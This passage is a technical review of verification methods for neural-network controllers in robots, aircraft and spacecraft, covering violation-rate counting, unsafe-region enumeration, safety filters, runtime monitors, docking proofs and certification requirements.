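*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) computes the violation rate, the share of the input space that is unsafe, by counting points on a fine grid. Its toy network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and must never output a negative number. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01, the network breaks this property at 8,951 of 10,201 points, a violation rate of 87.7%.

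### Counting violations

An ordinary verifier can count violations exactly if a program keeps halving the precondition:

1. Ask the verifier whether any input in the box breaks the property. If none does, the box has a rate of 0%.
2. Otherwise, ask whether any input in the box satisfies the property. If none does, the box has a rate of 100%.
3. If the box contains both kinds of input, cut it in half and return to step 1 with each half.
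4. Add up the volumes of all the 100% boxes and divide by the volume of X.

With a sound and complete verifier, the result is exact on the chosen grid, but the program may call the verifier very many times. For networks with two inputs and 64 ReLUs, exact counting took more than three hours. With five or ten inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours.

Marzari and colleagues proved that counting the inputs that violate a safety property is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the ways to make a 3-SAT formula true. A formula can be encoded as a network so that each solution corresponds to exactly one violating input.

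Their faster method, CountingProVe, estimates the rate from a small part of the precondition. It samples some violating inputs and cuts the box at their median, so that each side contains about half of the violations. It then keeps one side at random and repeats. After s cuts, the remaining box is small enough for an exact count, and the method multiplies the violating volume in that box by 2ˢ.

Each violating input remains after all s cuts with probability 2⁻ˢ, so the estimate is right on average even though the cuts are rarely exactly even. The program divides the estimate by 2^β, which limits the chance of an overestimate to 2^(−β). It repeats the procedure t times and keeps the lowest result. The chance that this result is too high is at most 2^(−βt), which is less than 1% for β = 0.02 and t = 350. Running the same program on the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper bound.

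After about four hours on one ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe put the violation rate for property 2 between 0.45% and 5.01%. Random sampling gives a narrower range for the same network and property. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) tested a million random inputs in 0.6 seconds, and 0.75% of them violated the property. A standard statistical bound puts this figure within 0.17 percentage points of the true rate with 99% confidence. However, sampling does not show where the unsafe region ends, and it misses rare violations. If one input in a billion violates the property, a million samples will almost certainly contain none.

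### Listing the unsafe regions

Enumeration returns the regions themselves, usually as a list of boxes. The sampling-based method ε-ProVe works as follows:

1. Combine the network's scores into one number that is negative exactly when the property is violated, such as the turn score minus the forward score.
2. Evaluate this number at 3,500 random inputs in the box.
3. If all the values are negative, list the box as unsafe. If none is, list it as safe.
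4. If the signs are mixed, halve the box and test each half. Stop at a minimum size and leave the remaining boxes unclassified.

If more than 0.5% of a box were unsafe, the chance that all 3,500 samples missed the unsafe part would be below one in 40 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, the chance of making this mistake in any of them is below 0.1%. Therefore, with 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of each "safe" box is unsafe.

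Marzari and colleagues tried ε-ProVe on two networks that steer a robot without a map. The property they used forbids a dangerous action when, for example, an obstacle is in front of the robot. ε-ProVe listed 64.7% of the precondition as safe for one network and all of it for the other. A conventional verifier confirmed the second result.

Two other methods aim for shorter lists of boxes. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of them, RF-ProVe, which trains many small decision trees on sampled inputs. Each tree divides the precondition into boxes. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes that seem to lie entirely inside the wanted region, then tests them with new samples and discards any that fail. Without this test, the error on two of three control tasks rose from 0.3% to about 3.5%. The 99.9% confidence applies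 to each box separately, so the chance of at least one bad box in a long list can be much higher than 0.1%.

*PREMAP* (2024) uses sound bounds instead of samples, so every input in the regions it finds is guaranteed to produce a given output. Because the regions do not overlap, adding their volumes proves a minimum share, for example that at least 90% of the inputs produce that output.

In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compare these methods with exact enumeration, using figures from the RF-ProVe study. The table shows two of the tasks. In the first, networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. In the second, an aircraft joins another in formation, and the networks were too large for exact enumeration.

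| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb or descend | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| Climb or descend | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| Climb or descend | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| Climb or descend | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Formation | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Formation | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
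| Formation | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Coverage is the share of the true region that the list contains, and error is the share of the listed volume that lies outside the true region. The coverage figures for the approximate methods are estimates from 10,000 samples. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) treats coverage as a measure of quality, not a formal guarantee.

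In the climb-or-descend task, the listed regions, which the survey calls unsafe, are the inputs for which the first of nine advisories scores highest. The figures therefore compare the methods' speed and accuracy but don't measure collisions.

For safety, errors matter more than coverage in a list of safe regions. An error there can be dangerous because it labels unsafe inputs as safe, while low coverage only makes the vehicle more cautious. Coverage matters more in a list of unsafe regions, since 90% coverage leaves a tenth of the unsafe region off the list and an error only causes needless caution.

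### A safety filter for a navigating robot

In their 2025 study of a Turtlebot and a drone boat, Marzari and colleagues use enumeration to build a filter that corrects a network's commands. They enumerate the unsafe regions in the box around each recorded collision, remove them and treat the rest of the box as safe. The unsafe regions also help set a minimum distance, d_safe, that the vehicle must keep from obstacles.

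The filter uses a control barrier function,

h = d² − d_safe²

where d is the distance to the obstacle. The vehicle is safe as long as h is not negative. The filter requires the rate of change of h to be at least −αh, where α is a positive constant, so h may fall only slowly as it approaches zero. For a robot driving straight at a stationary obstacle, this limits the speed to α(d² − d_safe²)/2d. With α = 1 per second and d_safe = 0.3 m, for example, the robot may drive at 46 cm/s when it is 1 m away and at 9 cm/s when it is 40 cm away, and it must stop at 30 cm. If the network's command breaks the limit, the filter makes the smallest change to speed and turn rate that satisfies it.

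In simulated tests of 100 runs, networks from three training methods all had collisions without the filter and had none with it. More runs also reached the goal with the filter. On a real Turtlebot, the filter reduced the collision rate from 24.9% to zero and raised the success rate from 72.7% to 100%, averaged over ten runs.

These are small samples. Even 100 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. The filter also reacts to obstacles that the sensors detect as the vehicle moves, and the experiments compare only the complete filter with no filter, so they do not show how much the enumerated regions contributed.

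Enumeration also revealed regions with no visible obstacle where the vehicle almost stopped because the network selected poor actions in open space. The filter helped it get moving again.

### Checking the states that a robot visits

The violation rate gives equal weight to every input in the precondition, including inputs the robot never encounters. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) check only the states that a robot passes through. They trained networks for a simulated TurtleBot3 with seven methods, running each method five times. The robot drives through a 10 m square arena with eight cylindrical obstacles, and its network turns 20 lidar values and a few other inputs into a speed and a turn rate.

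For every state on the recorded runs, the check has three steps:

1. Allow each input to be wrong by up to 0.01.
2. Use the verification tool POLAR to compute a range that contains every command the network could then give.
3. Take the lowest, middle and highest speed and turn rate in this range, which makes nine combinations. Simulate each one until the next decision and require the robot to stay more than 0.4 m from every obstacle.

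The safety rate is the share of states that pass. The table shows three of the seven methods. TD3 does not account for safety in training, RCPO penalises the average cost, and VIA, which He and colleagues propose, limits the cost of the worst tenth of runs. The cost is the number of steps on which the robot is within 0.5 m of an obstacle.

| Method | Runs with a collision | Average cost | Safety rate, all runs | Safety rate, successful runs |
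|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 15.0% | – | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| RCPO | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| VIA | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% | 99.6% |

The last column gives the percentage of states on successful runs that failed the check, which a collision count does not measure. This percentage ranged from 0.4% to 3.5% across the seven methods. In these states, a small sensor error could have brought the robot too close to an obstacle, even though the robot reached its goal.

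He et al. instead emphasise that RCPO has the lowest average cost but a lower safety rate than VIA. VIA also had fewer collisions than RCPO, so this comparison shows a weakness of average cost, not of collision counts. The safety rate has weaknesses too, since TD3 scores higher on it than RCPO despite colliding almost four times as often.

The VIA network then controlled a larger robot, a Clearpath Jackal, in 500 real runs. The collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0%, while the safety rate barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%. He and colleagues take the stable rate as evidence that the safety margins carried over. The results also show that a high safety rate is weak evidence that collisions are rare. A simulated run has about 90 states, so a 99% rate still leaves roughly one failed state per run, and one bad state can be enough for a collision.

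He and colleagues acknowledge that the check does not prove the robot is safe. POLAR's range is guaranteed, but the simulation tests only nine commands from it and runs only one decision ahead.

### From possible commands to a collision probability

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) calculates an upper bound on the probability of a collision over a whole encounter. It assigns a probability to each movement, whereas earlier proofs for aircraft networks treated a collision as possible however unlikely the necessary movements were. In its model, the intruding aircraft is equally likely to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or keep its vertical speed. The pilot's own aircraft responds one second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

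The calculation combines this model with a verifier's results:

1. Divide the possible situations into cells and use a verifier to find every advisory that the network could give in each cell.
2. Give every cell that contains a collision a probability of 1.
3. Work backwards one second at a time. For each possible movement, assume that the aircraft end up in the worst cell they could reach, and multiply that cell's collision probability by the probability of the movement. Add the results.
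4. If the network could give several advisories in a cell, use the one with the highest total.

Suppose a climb advisory in one cell has three possible outcomes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst cells they can lead to have collision probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.5. The total for the climb is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.13. If the network might also advise a descent in that cell, with a total of 0.05, the cell still gets 0.13, the larger of the two totals.

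The bound uses the worst case at every step, so coarse cells make it useless. In a simplified version of the problem, the first calculation gave a maximum collision probability of 1. Splitting the cells whose possible successors had very different collision probabilities reduced this bound to 0.03.

The full calculation took about ten days and proved that the collision probability is below 4.73% for encounters that begin in level flight, 40 seconds before the aircraft come close horizontally. For the worst starting situation, the bound is 6.05%. The true values may be lower, and simulations gave lower estimates.

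Unlike a violation rate, this result concerns collisions and accounts for how the network's decisions affect later situations. But it holds only if the assumed movements and their probabilities are correct. It is also a probability per encounter, so calculating the risk per flight requires knowing how often such encounters occur.

### Why a small unsafe region can still mean a high risk

The unsafe fraction of the input space can differ greatly from the probability that a robot encounters an unsafe input. Suppose a robot wrongly drives forward whenever all three forward beams read 0.2 or less. If each beam ranges from 0 to 1, this region takes up only 0.8% of the volume. But a wall shortens all three beams together, so a robot that spends a tenth of its time this close to walls would be in the unsafe region a tenth of the time.

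The readings that a single flat wall can produce satisfy an equation, so they form a surface with no volume in the input space. A network could therefore make the wrong decision in front of every flat wall and still have a violation rate arbitrarily close to zero. The rate also depends on the precondition, because adding harmless inputs lowers it without making the network safer.

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, replace volume with an operational profile, which describes how often each starting situation occurs. They divide the starting states into regions and calculate

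risk = sum over all regions of (probability of starting there × probability of failure from there)

A region that makes up 1% of the volume but accounts for 30% of missions gets a weight of 30%. The method was applied to an underwater robot that docks in a cage, using data from a real water tank. Its risk estimates were higher than those from simulation because the analysis counts a starting point as unsafe if any possible path from it might hit the cage.

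An operational profile is easier to defend for starting states than for later ones, because the controller determines where the vehicle goes next. In one of the ACAS Xu collisions, for example, the network steered the drone back into the intruder's path. Such a network can steer the vehicle into a region that random inputs almost never hit. Retraining the network or adding a filter also changes which states the vehicle visits, so engineers have to measure the state frequencies again.

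Small risks also accumulate. If each decision independently has a probability p of causing a collision, the probability of at least one collision in n decisions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A robot that makes ten decisions per second makes 36,000 per hour. If p is one in a million, the probability of a collision is about 3.5% in one hour, 51% in 20 hours and 97% in 100 hours. These figures assume that mistakes are independent. Real mistakes tend to cluster, which lowers the probability of at least one collision for the same average number of mistakes. However, a robot that repeats the same route every day also passes any dangerous spot on it every day.

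Sampling-based guarantees are far too weak for risks this small, because they typically allow 0.5% of a "safe" box to be unsafe. Reducing this to one part in a million, with 99.9% confidence, would require about 6.9 million samples per box, and the result would still only bound the fraction of the box's volume that is unsafe.

### When a graded answer is enough

Engineers can use a violation rate to rank networks that break the same property, and a list of unsafe regions to decide where to collect more training data. An error in either measurement wastes time or leads to a worse choice, but nobody relies on either result as proof of safety.

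A graded answer is evidence of acceptable risk only if it gives a probability of collision over a stated period or number of encounters, with a sound upper bound. It also needs a tested model of how the vehicle and its surroundings behave, and a realistic distribution of starting situations. A violation rate meets none of these requirements. The result of Katz and colleagues includes a sound upper bound, but it assumes the probabilities of the aircraft's movements.

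For a general property, even a tiny violation rate invalidates the proof that the vehicle is safe for unlimited time, because one violation is enough to let the vehicle leave the invariant. A complete list of the violations can restore the proof if an emergency brake covers them, as in the car-following example of Teuber and colleagues. But a list based on sampling may omit some violations, and the brake would not respond to those.

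## From a proof about the network to a verdict on the vehicle

A closed-loop proof shows that the vehicle stays safe if the proof's assumptions hold. If an assumption is false, the proof is still valid but does not apply to the vehicle.

### What the proof assumes

The example robot from the passive-safety rule drives at 1 m/s towards an obstacle that approaches at 1 m/s. At a distance of 1.804 m, the rule still permits the robot to accelerate. In the worst case, it accelerates for one control interval, then brakes and stops just before the obstacle reaches it. The table changes one of the proof's assumptions at a time.

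| Assumption | In the proof | In reality | Robot's speed at impact | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking power | 1 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 0.61 m/s | 3.405 m |
| Control interval | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.50 m/s | 2.434 m |
| Obstacle speed | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 0.34 m/s | 2.379 m |
| Sensor error | None | Obstacle 20 cm closer than measured | 0.18 m/s | 2.004 m |
| Actuator response | Brakes act at once | Brakes act 0.2 s late | 0.35 m/s | 2.214 m |

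The robot is moving at impact in every row, which passive safety forbids. Yet the proof is correct, and the network may have output a permitted command every time.

Engineers can write the rule to account for a weakness they know about. For example, Mitsch and colleagues proved a version for a robot that misjudges its own speed. If the true speed can be 0.1 m/s higher than the measured one, the required distance grows from 1.804 m to 2.024 m.

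A neural controller adds assumptions about which readings its sensors can produce and how its processor rounds numbers. The hardest assumptions to deal with are those nobody wrote down, such as the absence of reflections in the hallway car's lidar model.

### Monitors that compare the vehicle with the model

Mitsch and colleagues point out that a proof cannot show that its model is realistic, so they add a monitor, a small program that checks during the drive whether the robot and its surroundings still behave as the model allows. The model itself is unsuitable for this check because it contains differential equations and leaves many choices open, so ModelPlex turns it into a formula that a robot can evaluate quickly. VerSAILLE also uses ModelPlex to extract its permitted-command condition.

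At each step, the monitor takes the previous and current values of every quantity that can change, such as the robot's position, speed, acceleration and direction, and the obstacle's position. It checks whether the current values could follow from the previous ones under the model. The samples need not be equally spaced, as long as the time between consecutive samples never exceeds the control interval in the proof.

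For the passive rule, the part of the monitor that checks the controller's decisions has three conditions:

1. The obstacle's measured speed is at most V.
2. The robot is not moving backwards, and the controller has reset its timer.
3. The decision is one of three permitted kinds. The robot brakes fully on its current path, or it stands still, or it chooses an acceleration within its physical limits and a curve that fits its speed, with the obstacle farther away than the passive rule requires.

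If a check fails, the robot carries out a fallback manoeuvre, such as stopping. A shield that only corrects commands would miss many of the faults in the table, since the commands are all permitted. The monitor can also compare successive samples to detect when the robot is not following the controller's commands.

Detecting a fault may not be enough to prevent the collision. With the weak brakes from the table, the robot should slow from 1.05 to 0.95 m/s in the first tenth of a second of braking, but it only slows to 1.00 m/s. The monitor detects this at the next sample, when the obstacle is 1.40 m away. The robot now needs 3 m to stop, and the fallback is to brake, which it is already doing.

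A fast obstacle gives the monitor more chance to prevent a collision. If the monitor measures the obstacle's speed of 1.5 m/s while the obstacle is more than 2 m away, and the robot brakes immediately, the robot stops in time. A constant sensor error is worse, because the monitor may never detect it. If every measured distance is 20 cm too long, the change from one sample to the next looks normal. A stalled processor also stops the monitor if the monitor and the controller both run on it.

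The fallback also has to suit the vehicle. A spacecraft cannot simply stop, so researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed other fallbacks in a three-year programme called STARS. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes one that steers a satellite onto a closed elliptical path around its neighbour, where it can stay without using fuel or colliding. One of the programme's filters predicts where the network's command would take the satellite and switches to a verified backup controller if the path would leave the safe states.

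The programme also found that networks trained with a filter learned to depend on it in risky states, unless the training penalised each intervention. An engineer who counts only collisions would miss this dependence, because the filter prevents the collisions.

### A proof for spacecraft docking

Docking shows how far proofs about both safety and arrival currently reach. In the standard test problem, a 12 kg spacecraft moves in a plane towards another one, with thrusters that deliver up to 1 N in each of two directions. Its permitted speed in metres per second is

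0.2 + 0.002054 × distance in metres

which gives 0.41 m/s at 100 m and about 0.2 m/s on arrival.

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) proved that its controllers bring the spacecraft into a square 0.7 m wide around the target and keep it within the speed limit at every time step, so it arrives at no more than about 0.2 m/s. The largest proof covers starting positions up to 11 m from the target along each axis. In the original problem the spacecraft starts up to 150 m away, so the proof covers less than 1% of the possible starting area.

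Each controller has two layers of 20 neurons and comes with a certificate, a second network trained as a Lyapunov barrier function. The number it gives each state must meet three conditions:

- The number is at most 1 in every starting state.
- From any state with a number of at most 1, each step either reaches the goal or lowers the number by at least 0.0000001.
- The number is above 1 in every unsafe state.

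The researchers built the third condition into the certificate by fixing its value for all unsafe states, so the verifier Marabou only had to prove the first two. The proof guarantees that the spacecraft arrives, but its limit on the arrival time is too long to be useful. If the certificate's value can fall as low as −10, the value fixed for the goal, the spacecraft could take 110 million steps, or about three and a half years at one step per second. In simulations, the spacecraft docked in 50 to 60 steps on average with most of the network sizes tested.

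Keeping to the speed limit was much harder than docking. One network with two layers of 32 neurons docked in all of 4,000 simulated runs but kept to the limit in only 5% of them. A single certificate worked for starts up to 3 m away along each axis, though only two of five attempts succeeded. For larger regions, Mandal and colleagues chained several controllers together, each bringing the spacecraft to a region where the next one's certificate applies. The proof for starts up to 11 m away uses five controllers, and its fastest run took 5.7 hours.

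The same group tried other methods in its companion study, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*. For positions up to 25 m away along each axis, Mandal and colleagues proved that either the distance or the speed, each measured as the sum of its two components, decreases within 12 steps. They note that this does not prove arrival. It shows that the spacecraft eventually starts moving towards the target, but not that it keeps getting closer. The original network, with two layers of 256 neurons, failed the same check in many regions. In one counterexample, the spacecraft started less than a metre from the target and flew steadily away before turning round.

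They also tried describing the motion by distance and angle, which simplified the property but made the equations of motion highly nonlinear, and verification then failed. This supports the judgement of Hobbs and colleagues, whose programme took part in the docking research. They call the proof a state-of-the-art achievement, but say it also shows that the method is limited to networks with few inputs and outputs and vehicles with fairly simple dynamics. The docking network needs only two positions and two velocities, and the equations of motion are linear. The programme's later inspection tasks also involve rotation, sunlight and several satellites at once.

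### Docking results since then

Progress since 2024 has been uneven. In 2026, Akinwande and colleagues tested six closed-loop tools on a 40-step docking benchmark. Four of them, including the team's own, gave inconclusive results, and the other two did not support the problem.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, obtained a much larger proof by changing the controller. Their controller learns by gradient descent, like an ordinary network, but the result is a digital circuit that divides the states into cells and gives one fixed command in each, so the verifier can look up the command instead of bounding a network's output. If the verifier's analysis reaches an unsafe state, a repair program searches for a different command, going back to earlier steps if necessary, and changes only the relevant cells.

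They certified three such controllers for starts between 70 and 120 m away along each axis, with speeds of up to 0.28 m/s in each direction. The proof covers more than 850 steps, and the moments between them, until the spacecraft has docked from every starting state.

| Controller | Safe runs before repair | Cells changed | Time for repair and proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 15 minutes |
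| 2 | 100% | 0 | 23 minutes |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | 65 minutes |

Even for the third controller, the repair changed less than 0.001% of all cells. These results overcome the limit on starting distance, but the problem still has only four state variables and linear motion. Kresse and colleagues call higher-dimensional systems the most important remaining challenge.

*Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) relies on 10,000 simulated runs to evaluate a learned controller on a docking problem with six state variables. Even if no run failed, this could only show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.03% of dockings fail.

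A more rigorous proof does not make the model more realistic. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) describes docking proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proofs cover starts 1.1 to 1.3 m from the target, but the docking model sets no limit on thrust. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the model, but not that a real thruster can deliver the required force.

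### What certifiers ask for

Certifiers approve a vehicle or aircraft for a particular use, so they need more than proof of a property of its network. They ask for a defined operating domain, evidence that dangerous failures are rare enough, and requirements that engineers can trace from the vehicle down to each component.

A general property fits the first demand well. For the example robot, the chain runs from "be at rest in any collision" to a minimum distance, then to a set of permitted commands, and then to a query about the network. The assumptions become requirements on other components that engineers can test separately: the brakes must deliver 1 m/s², the computer must decide every 0.1 s, and the distance error must stay within its limit. A scenario property has no such chain because it was not derived from the vehicle's safety.

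Translating the requirements into formulas still takes judgement. The STARS team took its safety rules from a hazard analysis, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the formal meaning of the rules varied with the filter and the task.

The second demand, a defined operating domain, turns the remaining assumptions into limits on where and when the vehicle may operate. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for such a domain for both the learned component and the whole system. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, and the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE began a joint document for aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324. For conventional aircraft software, the supplement DO-333 already allows formal proofs to replace some tests if the method is sound and the applicant justifies its assumptions.

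The third demand is the hardest to meet. On large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

A proof avoids most of this testing because it rules out collisions whenever its assumptions hold. The collision rate can be no higher than the rate at which an assumption fails, but that rate also has to be tiny. If an assumption fails once in 10,000 hours, the proof guarantees only a collision rate below 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 100,000 times the target. A monitor whose fallback works 999 times out of 1,000 would reduce this to 10⁻⁷. It would help much less if the brakes were weak, because the fallback needs the same brakes.

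Some assumed quantities, such as the top speed of obstacles, have no natural limit. Mitsch and colleagues suggest setting that speed from a statistical model, for example at two standard deviations above the average, and treating the guarantee as a probability. If the speeds follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of obstacles are faster than that. Reducing this to one in a billion takes six standard deviations, and no realistic set of measurements can show that the bell curve is still accurate that far from the average.

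### How much a proof can settle

One position is that a proof under stated assumptions is the strongest evidence available. Mitsch and colleagues argue that tests and simulations can find faults but cannot show that there are none. A proof covers every run that the model allows. In a car-steering task, Kresse and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs without a failure, yet their verifier found a possible failure after three steps. The simulated car had almost never entered some of the cells that their program then changed. The possible failure may have been a false alarm caused by loose bounds, but the simulations could not have settled whether it was.

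A proof also lets engineers check a short list of assumptions, since nobody can inspect a network's decision for every input. For example, they can measure the vehicle's braking power on a test bench. If the vehicle crashes, investigators can compare the recorded data with the same assumptions.

The opposing position is that no proof about a model can settle whether a vehicle is safe in an open environment. Mitsch and colleagues themselves write that every model deviates from the real system to some extent. In the hallway experiment, tests on the real car exposed the missing reflections because those tests did not depend on the model.

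The two positions conflict only when someone presents the proof as a verdict on the vehicle. How much the proof can tell us about the vehicle's safety depends on who can enforce its assumptions. A warehouse operator can limit the speed of forklifts, remove reflective surfaces and test the brakes every morning. On a public pavement, the robot's owner can still test the brakes, but nobody can guarantee how fast cyclists will come round a corner.
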